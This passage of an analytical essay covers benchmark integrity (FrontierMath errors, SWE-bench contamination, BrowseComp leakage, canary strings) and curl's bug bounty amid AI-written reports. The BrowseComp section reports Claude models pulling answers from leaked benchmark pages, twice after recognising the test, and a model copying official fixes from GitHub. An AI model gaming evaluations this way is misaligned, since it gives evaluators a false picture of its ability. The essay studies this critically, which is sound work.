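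Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives this comparison for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. It solved 52 percent of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 percent of the 53 others. Epoch describes the difference as not statistically significant, which is right, but so small a held-out set can't show very much. For a model that solves about half the problems, the standard error of the difference is

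√[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)] ≈ 0.076

or 7.6 percentage points. The gap has to reach about twice that, 15 points, before it counts as significant by the usual standard. GPT-5.4 Pro's 10-point gap is compatible with no advantage at all, and also with an advantage of 25 points. Withholding half the solutions would have helped only a little, because the gap would still have had to reach nearly 12 points.

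On Tier 4 the difference is reversed. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI holds and 10 of the 20 held out from it, and concludes that there is "no evidence of over-fitting". That is a fair reading, but the gap is suspiciously large. If the two groups were equally hard, ten or more of the model's 15 successes would fall in the held-out group only about one time in 50. The held-out problems may be easier, in which case a model could have had some help with the other 28 and still done worse on them. Epoch could check by publishing the same split for models from Google and Anthropic, which have never had access to either group. If those models show the same gap, it comes from a difference in difficulty between the two groups.

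A held-out question also stops being entirely secret once someone uses it to test a model. Epoch ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the questions it was withholding from OpenAI passed through OpenAI's servers. It was more careful with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it ran on another firm's servers "for data security". There is no sign that OpenAI has searched its logs for the questions. If it did, it would still have to work out the answers, but it could afford to hire mathematicians to do that.

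These comparisons concern later models, so they can't settle what happened with o3. OpenAI's records could, because they should show who opened the problems and when, and whether anyone ran unfinished versions of o3 on them before OpenAI chose the final version. From the evidence available without those records, outright training on the answers looks unlikely, but the only support for McAleese's broader assurance is his word.

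### Errors that few people could see

Secrecy also let errors go unnoticed. In November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. By October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) put the figure for the original release at 7 percent, with known uncorrected errors in only 2 percent. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

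The final count of faulty problems was higher still, at 147 of the original 350, or 42 percent. On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a version that corrected 135 of them and removed the other 12. Unless Epoch changed what it counts as an error, the reviewers in 2024 had caught about one in eight of the faulty problems.

A model gets no credit for solving a problem if the answer key is wrong. If every fault had this effect, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 percent, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50 percent on Tiers 1–3 would have been close to the maximum. In October 2025, Epoch pooled the runs of many models and found that they had solved 57 percent of the problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. Allowing for errors in 10 percent of the problems, it inferred that about 20 percent were probably too hard for the models of the time. But 43 percent of Tiers 1–3 later proved faulty, almost exactly the share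 that no model had solved. The match is partly a coincidence, since a model can sometimes get credit on a faulty problem, but Epoch probably mistook many faulty problems for hard ones.

The corrections raised scores for all models but left their ranking mostly unchanged, because the errors had affected all of them. The corrections matter more to anyone interested in a particular score. Epoch had projected that a model would reach 70 percent in the first half of 2026. That may have been impossible on the old problems, but on the corrected ones Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. The outcome of a bet on the 70 percent threshold would have depended on which version of the problems the bet used.

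Secrecy surely helped the errors last. When a model's answer is marked wrong on a public benchmark, the model's developer can look up the official answer and complain if it is mistaken. With FrontierMath, only the authors, the reviewers, Epoch's staff and OpenAI could do that. Epoch offered bounties for errors, but people could claim them only for problems they were allowed to read. OpenAI was the only AI company able to check the official answers, and it had more reason to report errors that lowered its own models' scores than errors that lowered its rivals' scores. Epoch has not published how many errors OpenAI reported.

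But publication alone would not have been enough to catch the errors. One sample problem that Epoch released with the original announcement contained a meaningless formula, and no reader reported it for about four months. Epoch corrected another public sample only in January 2026, although several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written. Checking a problem that takes an expert a day is unpaid work, and most people who looked at the samples only wanted to see how hard they were.

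AI models have made it easier to check the problems for errors. A model can work through every problem without more people learning the answers, and because guesses rarely succeed, several models giving the same "wrong" answer is a good sign that the key is mistaken. Epoch found two faulty Tier 4 problems in roughly this way while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. But models can check the hardest problems only when they can nearly solve them, so many errors are found just as the benchmark stops being difficult.

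### Problems with no answer key

Publishing the problems would let everyone check them, but it would also let the answers into training data, which has spoiled other benchmarks. Glazer once suggested releasing 30 new problems a month and testing all the models on them immediately before making them public. This would limit the damage from both leaks and errors, but it would mean paying mathematicians for new problems indefinitely.

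Epoch's newer benchmarks avoid the dilemma by using problems that nobody has solved. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, launched in July 2026, mathematicians proposed questions whose solutions a computer program can check. There is no answer to steal, and a correct solution is a discovery in Hirshleifer's sense, whereas answering an old problem only repeated what its author already knew. Epoch alone owns this benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, any company can buy the checking programs, but only OpenAI had done so at launch.

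The method suits only some kinds of mathematics, because a program can check a proposed object or number much more easily than a long written argument. Epoch also guesses that between 10 and 40 percent of the problems have no solution of the kind it asks for, so a model's failure may not reflect its ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 open problems that partly addresses the limit on subject matter. The problems are written in the formal language Lean, so a computer can check a whole proof, and a model may either prove or disprove each statement.

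With open problems, a company gains much less by hiding its failed attempts. If it tries 27 models in private and one finds a proof, the failures don't make the proof any less valid. Hiding them does conceal what the proof cost, which is why the Erdős benchmark gives every model a fixed budget.

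## SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp: public pages that became exam answers

SWE-bench tests how well AI models repair software. Its answers were on public web pages before anyone thought of setting the questions, so its makers could not try to keep them secret, as the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath could with their problems.

One of those answers concerns Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its check on new usernames accepted names ending in an invisible line break. Somebody reported this, and a programmer fixed it by changing the end of a search pattern in two places. Django's users had good reason to want the fix published, and nobody had a reason to hide it. The report later became one of 500 problems in a benchmark, so any company selling a coding model could add a fifth of a percentage point to the model's score if it reproduced those two changes.

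### How a bug fix becomes a question

SWE-bench came out in 2023 with 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem begins with an issue, which is a public report of a bug or a missing feature, that the project's programmers later resolved. The model receives the report and the code as it was just before the fix. It writes its own fix, and the grader runs two groups of tests that the model never sees. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after the fix, while the second already passed and should still pass. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

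Many of these problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the number of reviewers as 93. Three people checked each problem independently. OpenAI kept 500 problems and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon began quoting their scores on the benchmark when they launched new models.

The answers to such a benchmark can get into training data without a leak, because a fix normally stays in the program. Every later copy of Django contains the repaired username check. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) studied six benchmarks built from bug fixes. Over 85 percent of the projects behind them are in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training AI models, and more than half of the fixes were still in the projects' code. A developer who downloads Django to teach a model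 to use it therefore collects answers without opening the benchmark.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 82 of these problems, or 59.4 percent, were flawed.

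In 35.5 percent of the 138 problems, the tests accept only one particular way of writing the fix. One problem involves changing a tool that draws diagrams of programs, and a model fails unless it names a function "get_annotation", which the question never mentions. In another 18.8 percent, the tests check for things that aren't in the question. For example, a fix to SymPy, a mathematics package, dealt with three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three even though the question describes only one.

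OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16 percent of the 500, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't explicitly mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django added this setting around version 4.1, which it had evidently learned from Django's later release notes.

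To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI used one model to prompt others. GPT-5 received each problem with its official fix and tests, then had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to produce details that were not in the prompt. After each turn, another model judged how much the tested model had revealed. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers, it could easily leak them in its prompts, so OpenAI ran a further check for this on the strongest cases and reviewed them by hand.

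All three models had seen some of the solutions or problem texts. GPT-5.2 produced the key lines of one fix after reading part of a sentence from the question. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview recited the username fix from only the problem's ID number. OpenAI published examples but no count for each model, so readers can't tell which model had seen the most. The company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

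### Bad tests and remembered answers

A test that rejects correct fixes lowers a model's score, and a remembered answer raises it. The two errors don't cancel out, because contamination helps some models more than others.

Suppose 16 problems in 100 have tests that reject any fix that doesn't use a name the problem never states. Two models can each repair 90 percent of bugs. The first has never seen the answers and fails all 16, so it scores 90 percent of 84, or about 76. The second remembers the required name in half of the 16 and scores about 83. Both scores understate the models' ability, and the seven-point gap comes entirely from memory.

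The flawed tests therefore made contamination more valuable, since a model can't work out an arbitrary name through programming skill. The 31 problems that GPT-5.2 should hardly have been able to solve are worth 6.2 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists that model, its predecessor and GPT-5.2 within one point of each other.

Some bad questions raise scores without contamination because they contain a solution that the model can copy. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study of SWE-bench in which nearly a third of the successful fixes were for problems where the issue or its comments gave the solution away.

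### How much of the score was memory

A model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out. The username check, for example, is easy enough that a good model would probably have repaired it unaided. To measure how much memory inflates a score, researchers have to test the model where memory can't help.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, did this by disguising the code. They renamed a project's files and functions, shuffled the order of the code and rewrote parts of it near the bug, all without changing what the program did. Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". Four models scored lower on the disguised problems. Three lost between 6.0 and 11.2 points, and renaming lowered their scores more than the other changes did. The fourth, which was tested only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage, lost 14.4 points.

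Strange names might simply make the work harder. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 problems that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. It solved 19 of them both with and without the disguise. On the old problems, the disguise had reduced the number this model solved by about a quarter. If strange names alone had caused that drop, the model should have solved four or five fewer of the new problems when they were disguised. The result supports the memory explanation, though 19 is a small number to rely on.

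The disguise also stops models from using legitimate knowledge, such as where Django keeps its form-handling code, which an employer would pay a programmer to know. The drop in scores therefore probably overstates how much the models relied on remembered answers, although a model might still recognise some of the bugs under their new names.

Wu and colleagues removed the suspect problems instead. They first tested whether a model had trained on a project by asking it to complete snippets that recur in the project and end in a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the preceding text. If a model that has never seen the project guesses right 10 percent of the time, it will get ten or more out of 30 right in only about one of every 2,200 sets of 30, so such a score is strong evidence of training. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training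 data ended.

Removing the contaminated problems lowered the top ten entries' success rates on problems of medium difficulty by more than a fifth. The effect shrank from 40 percent in 2023 to 5 percent in 2025, which suggests that newer models depend less on memory. The comparison is imperfect because many of the remaining problems had fixes that programmers later replaced, and those problems may be unusual in other ways.

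### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. To prevent contamination, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) took the 731 public problems in *SWE-Bench Pro* from projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code on the same terms. They expected the licences to discourage AI companies from training on the code. They also kept 858 similar problems private and took another 276 from the unpublished code of startups.

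In OpenAI's tests, contamination on SWE-Bench Pro was rarer, and no model could recite a complete fix. The licences may have helped, but the fixes also average 107 lines, which makes them much harder to recite than a two-line change to a username check.

The day after OpenAI made its recommendation, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, urged people not to follow it. Its author audited 100 random problems and found that the most common fault was overly lenient tests. One problem required that users be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. In another, the tests preserved an old bug, so a correct solution would fail.

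OpenAI came to a similar view in July. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it reported that AI agents supervised by a researcher marked 200 of the 731 public problems as broken, and human engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

By then, the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If no model could pass a broken problem, the highest possible score would have been about 70 percent, so models must have been getting credit for some of the broken problems. Lenient tests explain part of that credit. OpenAI's agents judged them the main fault in 4.1 percent of the benchmark's problems, and the engineers did so in 9.4 percent.

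Some models also looked up the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some copied fixes from the project history supplied with the problems. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark for this reason in June. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a leading model that copied official solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the problems it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those 351.

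OpenAI had something to gain from the retirement of SWE-Bench Pro. In Artificial Analysis's ranking, its coding agent Codex had scored 31 on that benchmark and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. After Artificial Analysis replaced it with a different benchmark, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and it passed one of Anthropic's entries. But OpenAI's criticism was sound. Scale AI, which had reason to defend its own benchmark, repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 problems.

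### What has replaced them

No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Verified. Epoch still runs it under the label "Flawed", after cutting off internet access and deleting the project history that contains the fixes. Artificial Analysis uses Datacurve's DeepSWE, and OpenAI has not named a successor.

Scale AI released its repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, in October 2026 with 642 problems. When reviewers corrected a question, a second engineer had to solve it from the new text alone before it was included. Models can't access any website during the test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of the problems, so the benchmark is now mainly useful for comparing smaller or cheaper models. Nobody knows how much of that score comes from memorisation. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes are older than the models, and that blocking the internet can't remove what a model memorised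 in training.

Other benchmark makers have stopped using old fixes. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, presents 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for the purpose, with 76 of them held out. The two newest benchmarks can disagree about which model is better:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | ExpertCrowd-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 46.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 63.7% |

Pigott chose the tasks because leading models found them hard, so the lower scores aren't evidence that the older benchmark was contaminated. The reversed order is a bigger problem for a company choosing which model to buy. Holding back three quarters of the tasks also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors, as happened with FrontierMath.

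Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that no leaderboard be trusted without an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leakage, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems. It would have helped readers of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, who saw a score of 80.9 percent but had no way to know that at least 16 percent of the problems were faulty.

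### BrowseComp: finding the answers during the test

BrowseComp tests how well a model finds things on the web, so it can't be run offline as a coding benchmark can. OpenAI made it from 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to track down. Its questions and answers have since appeared in other public material, where a model that searches well enough may find them.

In March 2026 Anthropic corrected its published BrowseComp scores after an improved check of the models' searches. In one setup, where several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked together, the check found 11 cases in which the model took an answer from benchmark material online. In two of these, the model had first worked out which test it was taking. Anthropic made similar corrections for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

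| Model and setup | Cases the new check found | Old score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |

The first correction is only 0.24 points because the model still got eight of the 11 questions right when Anthropic reran them with the leaked pages blocked. For the single-agent setups, Anthropic marked the suspect answers wrong without rerunning the questions, so those corrected scores may be slightly too low.

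The two cases in which the model recognised the test are more worrying than their effect on the score suggests. A developer can block pages known to contain answers, which works fairly well when a model finds them by accident but less well when it has identified the test, because it may then find material that nobody thought to block.

Leaks like these can matter much more for older tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of medical questions to AI agents that search the web. On MedMCQA, a set drawn from medical exams, one agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It answered about 98 percent of these correctly, compared with 84 percent of those where its searches found traces of the benchmark but not the question or its answer. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks added about three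 percentage points to its total score. Wang and colleagues estimated that leaks inflated scores by at most 4 percent on any of their tests.

One remedy is to keep replacing the questions. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) introduces 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. A program generates them from live web pages and can replace them as they leak. Frequent replacement makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's, because they will have been tested on different questions.

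### Canary strings

Benchmark makers can also put a canary string in every file, which is a long, arbitrary sequence of characters that would never occur by chance. AI developers can then filter any document containing the string out of their training data. If a model can recite the string, it has probably trained on marked files.

This works only if the string stays with the questions. People who discuss a question on a forum, translate it or post a worked solution will usually leave the string out. A developer also has to choose to run the filter. The method can't do much for SWE-bench, whose answers were in Django and other projects long before the benchmark existed. A developer could discard every file that mentions SWE-bench and still train on all the fixes. To avoid them, it would have to leave out Django, which would make its model worse at helping people who use Django.

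In its report on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes two further filters. The first removes documents that contain at least five exact question-answer pairs from a benchmark. The second, for longer texts, removes a document if more than 40 percent of its runs of 20 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) match a benchmark. Rewording easily defeats the second filter, since changing one token in every 20 leaves no matching run.

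Anthropic found that material from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, had got through all of its filters, including reworded questions, official solutions and answers written by other AI models. On one question, Claude Opus 4.5 made a mistake in its working and ended with 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it still gave the correct answer, 237.

### Accident and motive

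Most of this contamination can happen without anyone intending it. Companies gather training data in bulk, and any large collection of public code will contain Django and its fixes. Models from three rival companies could all reproduce some of the answers, as one would expect if the companies had collected the same public pages. AIME questions remained in Anthropic's training data even after the company tried to remove them.

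The scores are also evidence against deliberate training on the answers. The official fixes pass every test, so a model that had memorised all 500 would score close to 100 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but the leading models had plateaued at about 80. Chen and colleagues found some sign of leakage on over 65 percent of the problems for each model they examined, but the models could recall the fix or tests for a much smaller share, upwards of 18 percent. Such patchy recall is more typical of collecting public pages in bulk than of deliberately training a model on the answers.

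Gemini's recitation from an identification number included the text of the question, which is harder to explain by training on Django's code alone. The model may have trained on copies of the benchmark itself. That could still have been an accident, since the benchmark is public and widely copied, but a filter for exact matches should have caught at least some of the copies.

Incentives matter more when a company decides how carefully to filter. Filtering takes engineers' time and tends to lower the company's own score. If two models are equally good and contamination adds five points to a score, a company that filters thoroughly will appear five points worse than one that doesn't filter. Customers can't see the filters, just as they can't see how many variants a company tested on Arena. The leading models scored within a point of each other on SWE-bench Verified, so differences in filtering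 could easily have decided their order.

As with FrontierMath, a company has some reason to filter for the sake of its own research, but it can use private tests for that research and leave the public scores inflated.

When companies compete on a benchmark, people write about it and post its questions, solutions and results. This also spreads the answers without anyone intending it, so more of them leak than if nobody cared about the benchmark. Wang and colleagues found the most leakage in older medical tests, which people had been copying for years.

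Incentives also affect what a company reports. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for publishing evidence against their own models, but neither lost much by doing so. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 was slightly behind Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's correction for Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its score by a quarter of a point. A company that found that its best score was inflated by ten points would have far more reason to keep quiet and, as in Dye's model, could pass for a company that had never checked.

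## Bug bounties: paying people to report software flaws

An outsider who finds a security flaw in a company's software has less to lose by reporting it than a company has by admitting that its benchmark score is inflated, but may not gain much either. For years the usual reward was a safer product and thanks from the software's maker; a bounty adds money. The bounty for curl, a widely used program, uncovered dozens of real flaws, but it also attracted so many reports of nonexistent ones that the project stopped paying.

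### What a secret flaw could fetch

By the mid-2000s, someone who found a software flaw could also sell it. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market*, Miller (2007) collected the prices he could find for flaws and for exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system.

| What was for sale | Reported price |
|---|---|
| A flaw in Mozilla's software, bought by Mozilla | $500 |
| A flaw bought by the brokers iDefense and Zero Day Initiative | $2,000 to $10,000 |
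| An exploit for Windows Vista | $50,000 |
| An exploit for Internet Explorer | $60,000 to $120,000 |
| "Some exploits", according to a government official | $200,000 to $250,000 |

Mozilla paid so that it could fix the flaw. A buyer who wants to break into computers needs the flaw to stay unfixed, so much of the higher price is for the finder's silence, and the software's users stay exposed.

Charlie Miller had worked for the US National Security Agency for five years before he tried to sell a flaw he had found in a common Linux program. One organisation offered $10,000. Another agreed to his price of $80,000 so quickly that he suspected he had asked for too little. But it wanted the exploit to work on a particular version of Linux, and he had to hand it over for testing before being paid. After two weeks he grew nervous and posted a hash of the exploit on a public mailing list. The hash,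 a short string computed from the file, didn't reveal the contents but would let him prove later that he had the file that day. He eventually settled for $50,000.

Someone selling a software flaw can't show it to a buyer without giving it away. Miller points out that even a hint can reveal it. If a seller mentions that a flaw affects every version after 3.21a, the buyer can compare that version with the one before and find the flaw without paying. A flaw can also suddenly lose its value. Miller helped an acquaintance sell a flaw in PowerPoint and had agreed on $12,000 when he learned that Microsoft had already patched it, 24 days after the acquaintance found it.

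He considered a kind of prediction market whose contracts would pay out if someone revealed a flaw in a given product. The finder would buy contracts, publish the flaw and collect, without having to persuade any buyer that the flaw was real. But other traders would copy a well-known researcher who started buying, just as a rival can learn about a product launch from an insider's bets. And unlike a bounty, the contracts would pay even if the vendor had no chance to fix the flaw first.

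### "No more free bugs"

In March 2009, during a talk by Miller at a security conference, researchers Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a cardboard sign that read "NO MORE FREE BUGS", according to SC Media's *Software bug researchers hunt green*. Until then, researchers had given most flaws to vendors for free. Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors* quotes Miller as surprised that someone in the conference's hacking contest had used up an Internet Explorer flaw for a $5,000 prize, because he thought it would easily have sold for $50,000. Dai Zovi added that a finder who reports a flaw may be threatened or sued.

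In *No more free bugs (and WOOT)*, Miller (2009) urged researchers to stop giving flaws away, because companies would never reward the work while enough people did it for free. In a later message, Miller (2009) argued that the public would also benefit, because people would search harder for flaws if they were paid in cash than if they were only credited in an announcement.

That depends on who pays. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, objected that when private firms buy flaws to protect their own subscribers, everyone else is worse off, because more flaws stay secret for longer. It cited a 2005 model by Kannan and Telang in which such a market produced worse results than no system at all. Miller's argument is stronger when the vendor pays the bounty, because vendors normally want to fix the flaws they buy.

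### A deadline instead of a payment

A finder who doesn't sell a flaw still has to decide when to publish it. Publishing immediately warns users but also informs attackers, while telling only the vendor leaves the vendor free to do nothing. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes later, and many finders now set the publication date in advance.

The best-known deadline is 90 days, set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. If the vendor expects to finish within 14 days after the deadline, the team may allow the extra time and then publishes by day 120 at the latest. Otherwise it publishes on day 90. Before this policy, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the date for over a decade. Many fixes took more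 than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019).

Between February 2015 and July 2025 the deadline applied to 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days. They fixed 238 of the remaining 298 in the next 14 days, which suggests that they were working to the deadline. The team published the other 60 without a fix. The threat of publication gave vendors a reason to hurry even though nobody was paying them to.

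One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it endangers users. Google Project Zero replies that an attack usually requires combining several flaws, and that anyone skilled enough to build an attack from a single report could have found another way in. This reply was more convincing before AI models could do much of the work of building an attack. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security expert Himanshu Anand's argument that the 90-day disclosure window rests on outdated assumptions, including that the finder is probably the only person who knows about the flaw.

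If the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw is 0.2 percent each day, the chance over 90 days is about 16 percent. If better tools raise the daily chance to 1 percent, the chance rises to 60 percent over 90 days and 26 percent over 30. At that rate, a long wait mostly protects the vendor's schedule. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's usual disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027.

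Since July 2025, Project Zero has also published a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that this alerts companies that build the vendor's code into their own products, and that these companies often take a long time to pass a fix on to users.

### The curl bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish programmer, has led the project since the 1990s. In April 2019 it began to pay for reports of security flaws through HackerOne, a website that hosts bounties. The first awards were a few hundred dollars each, from donations. Later an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid roughly $500 for a flaw of low severity, $2,500 for medium and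 almost $5,000 for high. It also gave curl a share of the money for each bounty, so the project earned a little whenever it admitted to a flaw.

In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg called the scheme an "absolute and undisputed success" after five and a half years. It had received 477 reports, of which 73 described real vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs, 311 described neither and one was still undecided. Harry Sintonen had earned more than a third of the $84,260 paid to researchers. Most bad reports took only minutes to dismiss, but Stenberg worried about the long, well-written ones because they could take a lot of work to disprove.

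AI models made such reports easy to produce. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated in July that about 20 percent of the year's reports so far were "AI slop", his term for worthless text from an AI model, and that only about 5 percent had turned out to be genuine. Some of the remaining reports were probably also written by AI, but less obviously.

Curl's bounty ended on 31 January 2026, having paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to the announcement reprinted alongside Stenberg's *The pressure*. The official notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

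People were still reporting real flaws through the bounty at nearly the same rate. The total rose from 73 to 87 in about 15 months, or 11 a year, compared with 13 a year before that, but the team had to read far more reports to find them.

### The arithmetic of a worthless report

If a report has a chance a of earning a reward R and costs c to write, it is worth sending when

a × R > c

If a bounty pays $500 and a report has a 1 percent chance of being accepted, the report is worth sending if it costs less than $5 to write. Few people would spend an evening on a detailed report for an expected $5. But if an AI model can write one for ten cents, any chance better than 1 in 5,000 is enough.

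The sender doesn't count the reader's time. If each report takes an hour to read, maintainers spend 100 hours on 100 such reports and find one minor flaw. Stenberg wrote that each report to curl occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, which makes 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl.

HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send bad reports, but they can open new accounts. A refundable deposit, forfeited if the report is bad, would be harder to avoid. With a $10 deposit and a $500 reward, someone with a 1 percent chance of success would expect to gain $5 from the reward and lose $9.90 from the deposit. Someone with a 50 percent chance would expect to gain $250 and lose $5, so the deposit would hardly affect them. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds are a burden, and because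 a fee would deter some people with genuine findings.

A deposit would also do little to deter sincere senders. Many seemed to believe the AI model's output and thought they were helping. Someone who is sure a flaw is real expects to get the deposit back, and might send the report even without a reward.

Other evidence suggests that money was only part of the problem. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volumes had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg still suspects that money is a large part of the explanation, but admits he doesn't know why curl was affected more than the others.

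### After the money stopped

Ending the bounty seemed to work at first. In late February 2026, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl security moves again* that curl was receiving far fewer reports. He was cautious about the cause, because curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time and some senders may not have known where to submit reports. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

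| Period | Reward | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to about autumn 2024 | Yes | About 6 a month | 15.4% |
| 2025 | Yes | More than double the earlier rate | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Far fewer | No figure |
| Spring 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The volume of reports recovered without the return of the worthless ones. Stenberg (2026) found in *High-Quality Chaos* that nearly all the new reports showed signs of AI help and that most were very good. When someone asked on social media what curl had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". People who worked on Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and many other projects told him they saw the same trend, so a decision by curl can hardly be the main cause. Ending the reward may have kept some opportunists away, but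 better AI models would probably have raised the quality of reports anyway.

By late November 2026 curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as its bounty had paid for in nearly seven years. The people who find them again seem to value the credit. Over the past year or so Aisle, a company that searches for flaws with its own AI tools, has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other person or group has ever found. Aisle can use that record to advertise its business, and it has written about its curl findings on its blog.

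There are now too few people to assess and fix the flaws that others find. By May the maintainers were receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg's wife had raised concerns about his working hours. They refused all vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg had promised to keep helping paying customers during the break, but no new company signed up for a support contract. Bounties would not help much, because they pay the people who find flaws, and several of them may now find the same one. Stenberg has seen very detailed duplicate reports, which suggests that different people are running similar tools. If someone else would report a flaw next month anyway, a bounty only gets it reported a few weeks sooner.

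Many of the new reports describe problems that hardly matter. In November an automated scanner run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 of the others to be ordinary bugs. But in September the same scanner had led to the discovery of a much worse flaw. Under rare conditions, it let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. curl shortened its release cycle by two weeks to fix it. A week before the release, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the flaw existed, but withheld all details until the fix was available.

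Since 26 October 2026, the curl project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers slightly longer to use the flaws, a drawback Stenberg accepts. Over 90 percent of the reports in recent years were below high severity, so most of what finders once told curl in confidence is now public from the start.

### Bounties for AI safeguards

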